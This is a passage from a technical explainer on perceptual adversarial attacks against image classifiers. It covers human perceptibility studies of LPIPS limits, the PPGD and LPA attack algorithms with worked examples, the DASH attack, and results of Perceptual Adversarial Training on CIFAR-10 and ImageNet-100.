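| ReColorAdv (recolouring) | 0.03: 14% | 0.06: 42% | 0.12: 75% |
| PPGD (AlexNet LPIPS) | 0.25: 7% | 0.5: 9% | 1: 25% |
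| LPA (AlexNet LPIPS) | 0.25: 14% | 0.5: 27% | 1: 45% |

Each cell gives the limit and then the perceptibility. At the common L-infinity limit of 8/255, participants called 39% of the pairs different, even though they saw each image for only a second. Perturbations at that limit were clearly not invisible on these photographs, although they are often treated as if they were.

Laidlaw and colleagues describe limits with the same label as similar in perceptibility, which is roughly true only of the small limits. Perceptibility ranges from 6% to 14% for the small limits, 9% to 42% for the medium ones and 25% to 75% for the large ones. Their ImageNet-100 evaluation of classifiers uses the medium limits, so it includes recolourings that people noticed far more often than the other changes.

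They then computed the mean LPIPS distance for each attack at each limit and compared it with perceptibility. The correlation was 0.94 with AlexNet. A ResNet-50 with ordinary training did almost as well, and even an untrained network did better than L2 distance, which had a correlation of 0.88 according to the slides.

### How much a correlation of 0.94 shows

The correlation of 0.94 describes averages over groups of images, so it cannot establish that the distance is right for individual images. A threat model requires this because its limit applies to one image at a time. For example, if half the images in a group have a distance of 0.3 and the other half 0.7, and people notice only the second half, the mean distance is 0.5 and perceptibility is 50%. Both numbers would be the same if people noticed only the first half, although the metric would then rank the two halves in the wrong order.

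The design of the study also made a high correlation easy to reach. For each attack, the large limit is four times the small one, so both the distance and the share of visible changes rise across each row of the table. Almost any measure that grows with the size of the change will follow that pattern. This probably explains why L2 reached a correlation of 0.88, even though Sen and colleagues found that the L2 distance at which people first notice a change can differ about a hundredfold between kinds of change.

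LPIPS was still better than L2. Based on the squared correlations, a straight line accounts for 88% of the variation between groups with LPIPS and 77% with L2, so LPIPS left about half as much unexplained. The improvement is worthwhile, but smaller than the arguments against pixel norms might suggest.

The participants judged only ImageNet-100 photographs. Laidlaw and colleagues also used a limit of 0.5 for PPGD and LPA on the much smaller CIFAR-10 images, but the study didn't measure how visible the attacks' changes to these images are.

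### The same limit, but different visibility

Only two of the seven attacks, PPGD and LPA, took LPIPS into account. They searched for images that fool the classifier while keeping the AlexNet distance low, so only they test the metric as it is used in a threat model.

At a limit of 0.5, participants called 9% of the PPGD pairs and 27% of the LPA pairs different. At a limit of 1, they called 25% and 45% different. Some of these answers must have been mistakes, since participants also called some identical pairs different. If they wrongly answered "different" for 4.1% of the pairs in which they saw no change, they noticed about 5% of the PPGD changes and 24% of the LPA changes at a limit of 0.5.

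The 18-point gap at 0.5 is unlikely to be due to chance. With 2,800 pairs spread evenly over 21 groups, each group has about 133. Even if the five people who judged each pair always agreed, so that each pair counted as only one judgment, the gap would be nearly four times its standard error.

The table gives the largest distance each attack was allowed, not the distance it used. PPGD may have stopped short of the limit more often, which could explain part of the gap. Even then, the limit would still be a poor guide to visibility. A limit of 0.5 would permit images whose changes people notice more than a quarter of the time, and whether a test includes those images would depend on the attack's search method.

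LPA produced more visible changes than PPGD at the same limit, and it was also the more successful attack. Against a classifier trained on perceptual attacks, LPA succeeded on 98.4% of images at a limit of 0.5, compared with 68.6% for PPGD. Some of LPA's success may come from finding changes that people see but that the distance computed from AlexNet's features underestimates.

That is probably only part of the explanation, because LPA keeps a small lead when the two attacks are about equally visible. LPA at a limit of 0.5 succeeded 98.4% of the time with a perceptibility of 27%, and PPGD at a limit of 1 succeeded 91.8% of the time with a perceptibility of 25%. Comparing the attacks at similar perceptibility is more informative than comparing them at equal LPIPS limits, because the limit is supposed to represent perceptibility.

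Suppose a designer wants viewers to call at most 10% of pairs different. A limit of 0.5 meets that requirement when tested with PPGD, but with LPA at the same limit, viewers will call 27% of pairs different. Even at 0.25, the smallest limit tested, the figure for LPA is 14%. A limit calibrated with a weak attack can therefore be too high for a strong one, and a new attack may require a new study.

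### Choosing a limit

The safest way to choose a limit is to repeat the human study with the images that the evaluation will actually use:

1. Fix the exact formula of the metric, the network, its training data and the layers.
2. Decide how often viewers may notice a change, before looking at any results.
3. Run the strongest available attack at several limits.
4. Show people the pairs, with identical pairs mixed in to measure false alarms.
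5. Choose the largest limit that stays within the agreed rate.

The report should also describe the viewing conditions, because they affect the answer. *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025) describes an attack that adds noise to photographs of faces to stop image generators from learning a person's appearance from a few pictures. Twenty-six volunteers saw 30 pairs at each noise level, with the original and altered photographs side by side, and said which was altered or that both were the same. At 8/255 they picked the altered photograph 60.8% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing evenly among the three answers. In the study by Laidlaw and colleagues, people called 39% of pairs different at the same L-infinity limit. The images and attacks also differed, so the two figures do not isolate the effect of viewing conditions, but details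 are easier to compare side by side than in two brief displays.

The side-by-side test included no identical pairs, so it could not measure how often people report a change that isn't there.

A threat model should assume the viewing conditions of the setting it describes. The one-second test better matches a moderator glancing at thousands of uploads, while the side-by-side test better matches an expert comparing a suspect file with its original.

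### Comparing an attack with harmless edits

Human studies take time, so some recent papers instead report the attack's learned distance alongside that of ordinary edits. A value such as 0.067 means little alone, but readers can compare it with the value for a familiar edit.

Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, attacked models that answer questions about pictures. Their attack changes how confident the model appears while leaving its answer the same. With an L-infinity limit of 8/255, it gave these results:

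| Change | Mean LPIPS (AlexNet) | Mean SSIM |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression at quality 95, nearly lossless | 0.006 | 0.967 |
| The attack | 0.067 | 0.892 |
| Cropping two pixels and resizing | 0.074 | 0.696 |

The paper concludes that the change is about as large as a minor harmless edit, though it is noticeable on close inspection in a minority of images. The mean LPIPS does not reveal those cases. The highest value for a single image was 0.385, nearly six times the mean, so a report should include the spread or the maximum.

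By LPIPS, the attack (0.067) changed the image about eleven times as much as the JPEG compression did, but slightly less than the crop (0.074). The crop is a doubtful standard because it shifts the picture slightly, and LPIPS tends to score shifts too high. The attack's noise could easily be more visible than the crop. SSIM is even more sensitive to the crop. Its score falls short of a perfect 1 by 0.304 for the crop and by 0.108 for the attack, so the attack looks about a third as large as the crop.

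JPEG compression can mislead in the opposite direction. *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (2026) compares attacks with JPEG compression, blur and noise, and finds that JPEG had lower LPIPS values despite leaving significant artefacts. An attack that scores no higher than strong JPEG compression may therefore still be clearly visible. The best references are edits whose visibility people have tested, preferably ones that change the image in a similar way to the attack. For an attack that adds fine noise, random noise at several strengths would be a more useful comparison than a crop.

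The values from Khanmohammadi and colleagues also cannot be compared directly with the 0.5 limit from Laidlaw and colleagues. They probably follow the original LPIPS formula, whereas the limit uses a version with a square root, and there is no fixed conversion between the two. Researchers should therefore measure harmless edits with the same version of the metric that the attack uses.

### What a low distance does not establish

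Researchers do not agree on what LPIPS value counts as invisible. In the 2026 comparison with JPEG, blur and noise, one version of the attack had an LPIPS of about 0.24 at a strength that defeated the detector, and the paper calls this version reasonably imperceptible. *RAID* (2025), a dataset of adversarial images for testing detectors of AI-generated images, also has a mean LPIPS of 0.24 at an L-infinity limit of 16/255. *RAID* avoids calling any of its changes imperceptible and describes those at 16/255 as clearly measurable changes in structure.

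SSIM was around 0.96 for the first attack and 0.63 for the RAID images, so the two sets of changes were probably very different despite their equal LPIPS. But SSIM is not conclusive, because it can also miss differences. Another version of the first attack had an LPIPS of about 0.38 at the same strength, yet its SSIM was also around 0.96.

RAID also shows that a pixel limit controls the learned distance only loosely. At 8/255, the mean LPIPS was 0.09 with a standard deviation of 0.07. Images one standard deviation above and below the mean would score 0.16 and 0.02, an eightfold difference. Some of this spread may reflect real differences in visibility, since the same noise is easier to see in some pictures than in others, but determining how much would require human judgments.

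*How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat, 2026) states that a lower LPIPS or DISTS value supports a claim of lower measured distortion, but does not show that people cannot see the change or that the change lies below a visibility threshold.

Their experiment illustrates a less demanding use of the metric. They took attacks that limit the sum of all pixel changes and added a cap on the change to any single colour value. On ImageNet photographs, capping one attack at 4 levels out of 255 reduced its median LPIPS by 68% and its median DISTS by 62%, and the attack kept 95% of its success rate.

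With a cap, the median distance could fall simply because the attack succeeded only on images that were easy to alter. Shirian and colleagues therefore also compared the two versions on images where both succeeded, and the distances were again lower with the cap. This comparison requires no LPIPS threshold for visibility, but it still depends on the metric ranking the two kinds of change as people would. LPIPS and DISTS could share an error, since both rely on features from networks trained to classify photographs.

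## Finding adversarial examples within a perceptual limit

To test a classifier under the NPTM, an attacker looks for the allowed image that the classifier handles worst. Laidlaw and colleagues write this as a constrained problem. The attack must find the image x̂ that maximises

L(x̂), subject to ‖φ(x̂) − φ(x)‖₂ ≤ ε,

where the left side of the constraint is the LPIPS distance. L is a margin loss, similar to one that Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner used in a 2017 attack. A classifier gives each label i a score zᵢ and returns the label with the highest score. The margin loss is the best wrong score minus the score of the correct label c:

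L(x̂) = max zᵢ(x̂) − z_c(x̂), taken over all i ≠ c.

If the correct class, "cat", scores 5 and the runner-up, "lynx", scores 3, the loss is 3 − 5 = −2. The attack succeeds once the loss rises above zero.

### Why ordinary PGD does not work here

PGD needs a good direction for each step and a quick way to return to the allowed set. Pixel norms provide both, partly because their allowed sets are convex, so the average of any two allowed images is also allowed.

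A perceptual limit gives no such guarantee. For example, an image might have one pixel with value 1, and the metric might have a single feature, the pixel's absolute value. (Networks usually rescale pixel values, so some are negative.) With a limit of 0.5, the allowed set has two separate pieces, from 0.5 to 1.5 and from −1.5 to −0.5. It contains both 1 and −1 but not their average, 0. A network can compute an absolute value with two ReLUs, units that leave positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. *NCVX* (2022), which presents a general-purpose solver for such problems, points out that both the classifier and the LPIPS network contain ReLUs. The loss and the limit are therefore both non-convex and have kinks where the gradient jumps.

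There is also no formula for projecting an image onto the nearest allowed one. In *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness*, Liang, Liang and colleagues (2023) note that such formulas are mostly unavailable beyond the L1, L2 and L-infinity norms, so existing PGD methods do not apply to other distances. An attack under the NPTM has to approximate both the step and the projection.

### The PPGD step

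PPGD keeps the two-part structure of PGD. For the step, it replaces both networks with linear approximations around the current image. Let g be the gradient of the loss, and let J be the Jacobian of the features, a table with one row per feature and one column per pixel value. Each entry gives the rate at which one feature changes with one pixel value. A small change δ then raises the loss by about gᵀδ and moves the features by about Jδ. The best step of perceptual size η is the δ that maximises

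gᵀδ, subject to ‖Jδ‖₂ ≤ η.

Lagrange's method solves this exactly. At the best point, the gradient of the objective is a multiple of the gradient of the constraint. The objective's gradient is g. The squared constraint, δᵀJᵀJδ ≤ η², has gradient 2JᵀJδ. So for some number μ,

JᵀJδ = μg, which gives δ = μ(JᵀJ)⁻¹g.

The best step uses the whole allowance, so ‖Jδ‖₂ = η. This fixes μ and gives

δ* = η (JᵀJ)⁻¹g / ‖J(JᵀJ)⁻¹g‖₂.

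If the features were the pixels, J would be the identity matrix and δ* would be the gradient scaled to length η, the usual L2 step. The factor (JᵀJ)⁻¹ adapts the step to the metric.

Suppose an image has two pixel values, with J = diag(2, 0.5), g = (1, 1) and η = 0.1. The metric is four times as sensitive to the first value as to the second, while the loss responds equally to both.

1. JᵀJ = diag(4, 0.25), so (JᵀJ)⁻¹g = (0.25, 4).
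2. Multiplying by J gives (0.5, 2), which has length √4.25 = 2.06.
3. Scaling by 0.1/2.06 gives δ* = (0.012, 0.194).

The second value changes sixteen times as much as the first because the formula squares the fourfold difference in sensitivity. The step raises the loss by 0.206, compared with 0.097 for a plain gradient step of the same perceptual size, (0.049, 0.049).

### Solving for the step without the matrix

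The exact formula is far too expensive for real images. A photograph of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values, so JᵀJ would have about 23 billion entries. Laidlaw and colleagues instead solve JᵀJδ = g approximately with the conjugate gradient method, which never needs the matrix itself, only its product with one vector v at a time. They compute each product in two stages:

1. Move the image slightly along v and measure how the features change. Dividing by the size of the move gives Jv.
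2. Use backpropagation, the standard way of computing a network's gradients, to multiply the result by Jᵀ.

They run five iterations and rescale the answer to perceptual length η.

In the two-pixel example, the first iteration changes both values equally, which is the direction of the plain gradient, and the second gives the exact answer. In general the method can need as many iterations as there are unknowns, so five iterations on 150,528 values give only a rough solution. The PPGD step therefore probably puts less weight on the insensitive directions than the exact formula would. Stopping early also avoids a case where the formula fails. If some change affects no feature, JᵀJ has no inverse, and the linearised problem allows a step of any size in that direction.

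### The metric's blind directions

As in the two-pixel example, any successful search under a learned distance will tend to favour changes that damage the classifier most relative to how much the features respond. The metric is working as intended if people are also insensitive to those changes. Any that people do see are blind directions of the metric, and the attack will drift towards them even if nobody designed it to.

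Berardino, Ballé and colleagues (2017), in *Eigen-Distortions of Hierarchical Representations*, tested how well such directions match human vision. They used the same matrix, JᵀJ, to find the changes to which a model's features respond most and least, and added them to six photographs. Volunteers compared each altered photograph with the original, and the researchers measured how strong a change had to be for them to pick out the altered version 75% of the time. If the model is good, people should detect the "most noticeable" change at a much lower strength than the "least noticeable" one.

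In an experiment with ten volunteers and six layers of VGG16, the early layers predicted human sensitivity better than the deep ones. The changes that deep layers barely responded to were generally easier for people to see. A second experiment, with 19 volunteers, compared models fitted to human ratings of image quality. A generic network, a weighted VGG16 and a small model of early visual processing all predicted held-out ratings well, with correlations between 0.82 and 0.86. But the small model, which has 12 parameters, predicted people's sensitivity to its extreme directions much better than the other two did for theirs. *Discriminating image representations with principal distortions* (2024) cites the result as an example of models that fit quality ratings equally well but make very different predictions about individual distortions.

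A metric's agreement with human ratings therefore doesn't show which changes it will miss, and those are the changes that matter under attack. The experiments used grey images and features without the LPIPS normalisation, so they don't measure which changes AlexNet LPIPS itself misses.

### Returning to the allowed set

After each PPGD step, the image may lie outside the limit. Laidlaw and colleagues tried two ways of bringing it back.

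Bisection searches along the straight line from the original image to the altered one. It tests the midpoint, keeps the half that contains the limit and repeats this ten times, which locates a crossing to within about a thousandth of the line's length. This shrinks the whole change by one factor. The search takes eleven forward passes through the LPIPS network (a forward pass computes the activations for one image).

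Newton's method follows the gradient of the distance instead. Each iteration estimates how far the image must move in that direction to reach the limit, then aims 0.01 beyond it. The method usually needs two or three iterations, each with one forward pass and one backward pass to compute gradients. The original image needs one more forward pass.

Bisection and Newton's method reduce the change to the pixels differently. With the same J as before, suppose the attack has changed the pixels by (0.1, 0.4). The features have moved by (0.2, 0.2), a distance of 0.283, which exceeds the limit of 0.2. Bisection shrinks the change to (0.071, 0.283). Newton's method reaches (0.022, 0.374) after two iterations, removing most of the change to the first pixel and very little from the second. With g = (1, 1), the loss is 0.354 above its starting value after bisection and 0.396 above it after Newton's method.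 So the projection, like the step, can push an attack towards directions in which the metric is insensitive.

### LPA: a charge for leaving the limit

LPA does not solve for a special step. It lets the image leave the allowed set temporarily and subtracts a penalty from the loss when it does. The attack maximises

L(x̂) − λ max(0, d(x, x̂) − ε).

Inside the limit the penalty is zero. Outside, it grows in proportion to the excess distance, and the multiplier λ sets the rate.

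Each step follows the gradient of this expression, scaled to a chosen LPIPS length. To find the scale, LPA makes a trial move of length 0.1 in pixel space and measures the LPIPS distance it covers. If the trial move covers an LPIPS distance of 0.02, each unit of pixel movement adds about 0.2, so a step of LPIPS size 0.5 needs a pixel movement of 2.5. The step size starts near ε and shrinks to a tenth of that, which allows large moves early and fine adjustments later.

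The right λ varies between images, so LPA starts at 0.01 and runs a full series of steps. If the image ends outside the limit, LPA multiplies λ by ten and runs the series again. Over five rounds, λ can take the values 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100. A final projection moves any image that is still outside the limit back inside it.

The two-pixel metric shows why the multiplier matters. Suppose LPA has changed both pixels by 0.06, which puts the distance just beyond a limit of 0.1. The gradient of the distance there is (1.94, 0.12), and the gradient of the loss is (1, 1).

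- With λ = 0.01, the combined gradient is (0.98, 1.00). The penalty hardly matters, and the image moves further out.
- With λ = 1, it is (−0.94, 0.88). The attack undoes the change to the first pixel while still increasing the second.
- With λ = 10, it is (−18.4, −0.2), and the image heads back towards the limit.

With λ = 1 the image would never converge. Each unit added to the second pixel raises the loss by 1 but the distance by only 0.5, so moving past the limit still increases the objective. With λ = 10 the penalty outweighs the gain. The case λ = 1 also shows that LPA can end up changing the insensitive pixel more than the other one, without computing (JᵀJ)⁻¹.

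The same approach can be used with other metrics. *Perceptually Constrained Adversarial Attacks* (2021) enforces SSIM-based limits using multipliers that are updated during the search. It warns that the search is not guaranteed to find the solution because the problem is non-convex. *R-LPIPS* (2023) runs PPGD and LPA with a hardened metric in place of LPIPS.

### The cost of each search

For testing, Laidlaw and colleagues ran PPGD and LPA for 40 steps. They used AlexNet to measure distance and ten bisection iterations for projection. With these settings, their formulas give 612 forward and 412 backward passes per image for LPA, counting 40 steps for each of the five multipliers, and 800 of each for PPGD. Bisection needs no backward passes, however, so by the paper's breakdown about 280 backward passes would be enough for PPGD. A 200-step PGD attack under a pixel norm takes 200 forward and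 200 backward passes.

According to *On the effectiveness of adversarial training against common corruptions* (2021), both attacks take too much computation to use efficiently in adversarial training. Laidlaw and colleagues train with a shorter version, Fast-LPA, which makes a single run with λ rising from 1 to 10 and skips the final projection. Ten steps take 21 forward and 11 backward passes when the classifier itself is used to measure distance, or 31 and 21 when AlexNet is used. Ten steps of PGD take 10 of each. Without the projection, some images fall outside the limit, so Fast-LPA cannot be used as a test.

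### Results on one classifier

Laidlaw and colleagues compared the variants on a single ResNet-50 trained with Perceptual Adversarial Training (PAT) on ImageNet-100. The table gives its accuracy under attack, so lower figures mean stronger attacks.

| Attack | Network measuring the distance | Limit | Bisection | Newton's method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPGD | The classifier itself | 0.25 | 43.3% | 49.7% |
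| PPGD | AlexNet | 0.5 | 45.2% | 28.7% |
| LPA | The classifier itself | 0.25 | 39.6% | 53.8% |
| LPA | AlexNet | 0.5 | 4.2% | 2.4% |

The choice of network matters most for LPA. Accuracy against LPA was between 39.6% and 53.8% when the classifier's own features set the limit, and between 2.4% and 4.2% when AlexNet's did. The limits only roughly correct for the difference in scale between the networks, so unequal limits may explain some of the gap. But they cannot explain all of it, because PPGD with bisection did about equally well under both. LPA seems to benefit much more than PPGD with bisection from measuring distance with a separate network.

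The better projection also depends on the network used to measure distance. Newton's method made both attacks stronger with AlexNet and weaker with the classifier's own features. Laidlaw and colleagues don't explain this, but the two-pixel example suggests a reason. Newton's method removes the changes to which the measuring network is most sensitive. Changes that mainly affect the classifier can therefore survive if that network is AlexNet, but if it is the classifier itself, the projection may remove the changes that were fooling it.

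A weak search can miss adversarial examples, so the lowest accuracy measured for a given allowed set is the most informative. This classifier's accuracy under the AlexNet limit is therefore at most 2.4%, even though PPGD with bisection alone gave an estimate of 45.2%.

### A check with a general-purpose solver

Liang, Liang and colleagues (2022), in *Optimization for Robustness Evaluation beyond ℓp Metrics*, ran an independent test with PWCF, a method built on PyGRANSO, a general solver for constrained problems. The solver uses past gradients to estimate the curvature of the loss and the limit, chooses each step's length by testing candidates, and reports how far the final image violates the limit. It works on functions with kinks, so it can handle networks with ReLUs.

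A loss that can rise without bound may dominate the search, so that the solver keeps raising it after the classifier is fooled instead of returning to the limit. Liang and colleagues therefore capped the margin loss at 0.01, just above the value at which the attack succeeds. They tested the attack, with a limit of 0.5, on an ImageNet-100 classifier trained with AlexNet-bounded PAT. They also tried cross-entropy, the standard training loss, which depends on the probability the classifier gives the correct label.

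| Search | Success, margin loss | Outside the limit | Success, cross-entropy | Outside the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-LPA | 56.8% | 41.6% | 3.5% | 73.8% |
| PPGD | 38.5% | 0% | 25.5% | 5.4% |
| LPA | 97.0% | 0% | 80.5% | 0% |
| PWCF | 100% | 0% | 93.6% | 0.6% |

Only images within the limit count as successes. With the margin loss, PWCF found an adversarial example for every image, while PPGD failed on 61.5%. Fast-LPA is unsuitable for testing because two-fifths of its images exceeded the limit.

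Laidlaw and colleagues reported 68.6% success for PPGD at the same limit, against a classifier trained in the same way. Differences in the loss or the projection could explain the lower figure here. PPGD's result seems to depend heavily on its settings, whereas LPA's success rate was similar in both evaluations, at 98.4% and 97.0%.

In tests with pixel norms, Liang and colleagues found that PWCF could take about ten times as long as Auto-PGD, so they recommend it for evaluation rather than training. In their 2023 paper, they also favour searching for the smallest distance at which the classifier's answer changes, instead of using a fixed limit, because this gives each image its own robustness radius. Under a fixed limit of 0.5, an image that fails at 0.1 and one that fails at 0.45 count the same, although the second is much harder to attack.

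### Attacks with a penalty and no limit

Many attacks use a perceptual metric without setting a limit. They add the perceptual distance to the loss and minimise the sum, so a larger change is acceptable if it fools the classifier sufficiently better. *Demiguise Attack* (2021) does this with learned perceptual similarity, using Carlini and Wagner's optimisation techniques. Its formula resembles LPA's, but it penalises every change and guarantees no maximum distance, whereas LPA penalises only changes beyond the limit and ends with a projection.

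A more recent case is DASH, from Nafi, Rahaman and colleagues (2025), in *DASH*. It combines existing attacks instead of searching the pixels directly. Its pool contains ten attacks, among them PGD and the Carlini-Wagner attack (CW), plus an option that leaves the image unchanged. DASH works in stages:

1. Every attack in the pool produces its own altered version of the current image.
2. DASH takes a weighted average of these versions. The weights are positive and add up to one.
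3. The average becomes the input to the next stage.

With three stages and eleven options there are only 33 weights to learn. DASH learns them over batches of images and then uses the same weights for every image. The loss it minimises is

1.3 × p + 1.0 × (1 − SSIM),

where p is the probability the classifier gives the correct label. The default penalty is therefore SSIM, not a learned metric. These numbers set an exchange rate. Reducing p from 0.5 to 0.1 lowers the first term by 0.52, which would justify a drop in SSIM of up to 0.52, a drastic change to the picture. The attack stays mild only if milder changes are enough.

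Nafi and colleagues tested DASH on 1,000 images from each of three datasets, against seven adversarially trained classifiers. These results are for one of the classifiers, trained on CIFAR-100, a set of tiny photographs in 100 categories. AdvAD is a recent attack based on diffusion, the technique behind many image generators.

| Attack | Success | Average success with filters | SSIM | LPIPS | Seconds per image |
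|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CW | 100% | 84.1% | 0.944 | 0.0153 | 0.11 |
| AutoAttack | 82.6% | 76.8% | 0.921 | 0.0167 | 0.33 |
| AdvAD | 82.2% | 79.1% | 0.832 | 0.0288 | 0.51 |
| DASH | 100% | 99.8% | 0.944 | 0.0139 | 0.96 |

The third column averages the unfiltered result with four others in which a filter, such as JPEG compression, cleaned the image before classification. DASH's advantage over CW comes entirely from these filtered results. CW stops strengthening the attack once the classifier gives a wrong answer, so light filtering can restore the right one. DASH keeps lowering the probability of the correct label, so its images still fool the classifier after filtering.

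On the same classifier, average success rose from 51.9% with one stage to 99.5% with two. Nafi and colleagues suggest that chaining stages helps the search escape poor solutions. But the second stage also changed the images more, raising LPIPS from 0.0027 to 0.0115 and lowering SSIM from 0.985 to 0.946. Some of the improvement may come from this larger distortion, and separating the two effects would require a comparison at equal distance.

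Replacing SSIM with LPIPS in the loss gave nearly the same success rate, 99.8%. The images had a slightly higher LPIPS, 0.0155 instead of 0.0139, even though the loss now penalized LPIPS directly. A likely reason is that the two metrics differ in scale. At these distortions, 1 − SSIM is about 0.056, roughly four times the LPIPS value, so the LPIPS term would have restrained the attack less unless it had a larger weight.

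The reported distances are averages, and Nafi and colleagues judged visibility with metrics rather than human raters. They also write that an attack cannot strictly clip an image to an SSIM or LPIPS budget. For LPIPS, at least, bisection can bring any image within a limit by shrinking the perturbation, although the image may then be classified correctly. Applying bisection to every DASH image and counting those that are still misclassified would give a success rate that could be compared with LPA's, provided both attacks used the same version of LPIPS and the same limit.

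## Training classifiers against perceptual attacks

Perceptual Adversarial Training (PAT) is adversarial training with a learned distance in place of the pixel norm. Laidlaw and colleagues look for the weights θ that minimise the average, over the training images, of

max loss(F_θ(x̂), c), taken over all x̂ with d(x, x̂) ≤ ε.

The loss is cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the classifier gives the correct label. It is 0.69 at a probability of 0.5 and 2.30 at 0.1. Fast-LPA, the shortened attack without a final projection, stands in for the maximum. One training step runs as follows:

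1. Take a batch of labelled images (50 on CIFAR-10, 128 on ImageNet-100) and classify them.
2. Pick out the images that the classifier already gets right, and leave the others as they are.
3. Run ten steps of Fast-LPA on each image picked out, using the classifier's current weights.
4. Compute the cross-entropy on the resulting batch, with the original labels.
5. Adjust the weights to lower it.

If warps, recolourings and faint noise all have small learned distances, training under one limit should help against all of them, and also against kinds of change that nobody thought to list.

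### A fixed metric or a moving one

In AlexNet-bounded PAT, a separate AlexNet with frozen weights measures the distance, so the distance between any two images stays the same throughout training. For CIFAR-10, Laidlaw and colleagues first trained this AlexNet on that dataset.

Self-bounded PAT computes its distance metric from the activations of the classifier being trained, so step 5 changes both the classifier and the metric. As a result, nobody can predict which images the training will cover.

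The classifier's weights are random at the start of training. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that this does little harm, since even an untrained network's distances matched visibility better than L2 did in their human study. The features might also become more sensitive during training, which would shrink the set of allowed images and make the task easier. Adversarial training normally treats the altered images as fixed when it updates the weights, so it wouldn't directly reward this change, but it wouldn't prevent it either.

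### The 2021 results

In a 2021 conference paper, Laidlaw and colleagues trained ResNet-50 classifiers in various ways and measured union accuracy, the share of images that a classifier gets right under every attack on a list. For ImageNet-100, the list had five attacks, each at the medium limit from the human study: 4/255 for L-infinity, 1,200 for L2 (on pixel values from 0 to 255), 0.125 for JPEG, 0.05 for StAdv and 0.06 for ReColorAdv.

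| Training | Unaltered | L-infinity | L2 | JPEG | StAdv | ReColorAdv | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 89.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.4% | 0.0% |
| L-infinity | 81.7% | 55.7% | 3.7% | 10.8% | 4.6% | 37.5% | 0.5% |
| L2 | 75.3% | 46.1% | 41.0% | 56.6% | 22.8% | 31.2% | 12.3% |
| One of the five at random | 78.6% | 38.3% | 26.4% | 61.3% | 1.4% | 32.5% | 0.9% |
| PAT, self-bounded | 72.6% | 45.0% | 37.7% | 53.0% | 51.3% | 45.1% | 32.5% |
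| PAT, AlexNet-bounded | 75.7% | 46.8% | 41.0% | 55.9% | 39.0% | 40.8% | 25.5% |

Union accuracy can't exceed the lowest accuracy under any single attack. L2 training reached only 22.8% under StAdv, so its union accuracy could be no higher than that, well below PAT's 32.5%. PAT's advantage came from warps and recolourings, since it did about as well as L2 training or slightly worse under L-infinity, L2 and JPEG attacks.

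The CIFAR-10 test left out JPEG. It used limits of 8/255 for L-infinity, 1 for L2 (on pixel values from 0 to 1), and the original limits for StAdv and ReColorAdv.

| Training | Unaltered | L-infinity | L2 | StAdv | ReColorAdv | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | 86.8% | 49.0% | 19.2% | 4.8% | 54.5% | 1.0% |
| L2 | 85.0% | 39.5% | 47.8% | 7.8% | 53.5% | 4.0% |
| All four, average loss | 86.8% | 39.9% | 39.6% | 20.3% | 64.8% | 14.7% |
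| All four, highest loss | 84.0% | 25.7% | 30.5% | 40.0% | 63.8% | 21.4% |
| Manifold regularisation | 72.1% | 36.8% | 43.4% | 28.4% | 63.1% | 21.2% |
| PAT, self-bounded | 82.4% | 30.2% | 34.9% | 46.4% | 71.0% | 21.9% |
| PAT, AlexNet-bounded | 71.6% | 28.7% | 33.3% | 64.5% | 67.5% | 27.8% |

The strongest of the multiple-attack methods ran all four attacks on each image and trained on whichever gave the highest loss. Self-bounded PAT matched it in a quarter of the training time without using any of the four attacks, and AlexNet-bounded PAT beat it by six points. Manifold regularisation, a 2020 method by Charles Jin and Martin Rinard, uses no adversarial examples but came close to self-bounded PAT. Its accuracy on unaltered images was ten points lower, however.

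### Evidence that does not depend on the metric

Accuracy under PPGD or LPA depends on LPIPS, because the LPIPS limit determines which images the attack may use. If LPIPS wrongly puts a harmless change outside the limit, the attack can't use that change and the classifier looks more robust than it is. The limits on the other attacks are set in brightness levels, pixel displacements and colour shifts, without a learned metric, so an error in LPIPS could make PAT's training less useful but could not inflate its score on those attacks. The union accuracies above are therefore better evidence for PAT than its accuracy under an LPIPS limit.

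Accuracy is much lower under LPA. With an AlexNet limit of 0.5, the most robust PAT classifiers got 9.8% of images right on CIFAR-10 and 2.4% on ImageNet-100. PAT therefore gives very little robustness under the threat model it trains for, but a useful amount against several narrower ones.

Four or five attacks are a small sample of what an attacker might try, and Laidlaw and colleagues had some knowledge of them when they designed the training. They measured the LPIPS distances of the CIFAR-10 test attacks and chose a lower training limit for self-bounded PAT than for AlexNet-bounded PAT because the distances were smaller for the self-bounded version. They used AutoAttack for the pixel norms but had no equally well-tested attack for warps or recolourings, so the accuracies reported for those could be somewhat too high.

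### How far the training examples strayed

On CIFAR-10, PAT beat specialised training against two attacks. AlexNet-bounded PAT got 64.5% accuracy under StAdv, compared with 53.9% for a classifier trained on StAdv itself, and self-bounded PAT got 71.0% under ReColorAdv, compared with 65.0% for the specialist. Laidlaw and colleagues suspected that PAT did better simply because it trained on larger changes, so they retrained the specialists at double the usual limit. The specialists then reached 76.1% under StAdv and 81.2% under ReColorAdv. The size of the training changes evidently matters a lot, but it is unclear how much of PAT's advantage comes from this.

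Because Fast-LPA skips the projection, some of its images exceed the stated limit. Laidlaw and colleagues tested what happens when a projection brings them back, and also tried other limits:

| PAT on CIFAR-10 | Limit | Unaltered | L-infinity | StAdv | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-bounded, no projection | 0.4 | 84.1% | 31.1% | 10.3% | 4.9% |
| Self-bounded, with projection | 0.5 | 83.9% | 35.7% | 17.9% | 5.8% |
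| Self-bounded, no projection | 0.5 | 82.4% | 30.2% | 46.4% | 21.9% |
| AlexNet-bounded, no projection | 0.7 | 80.0% | 35.5% | 33.2% | 16.7% |
| AlexNet-bounded, no projection | 1.0 | 71.6% | 28.7% | 64.5% | 27.8% |

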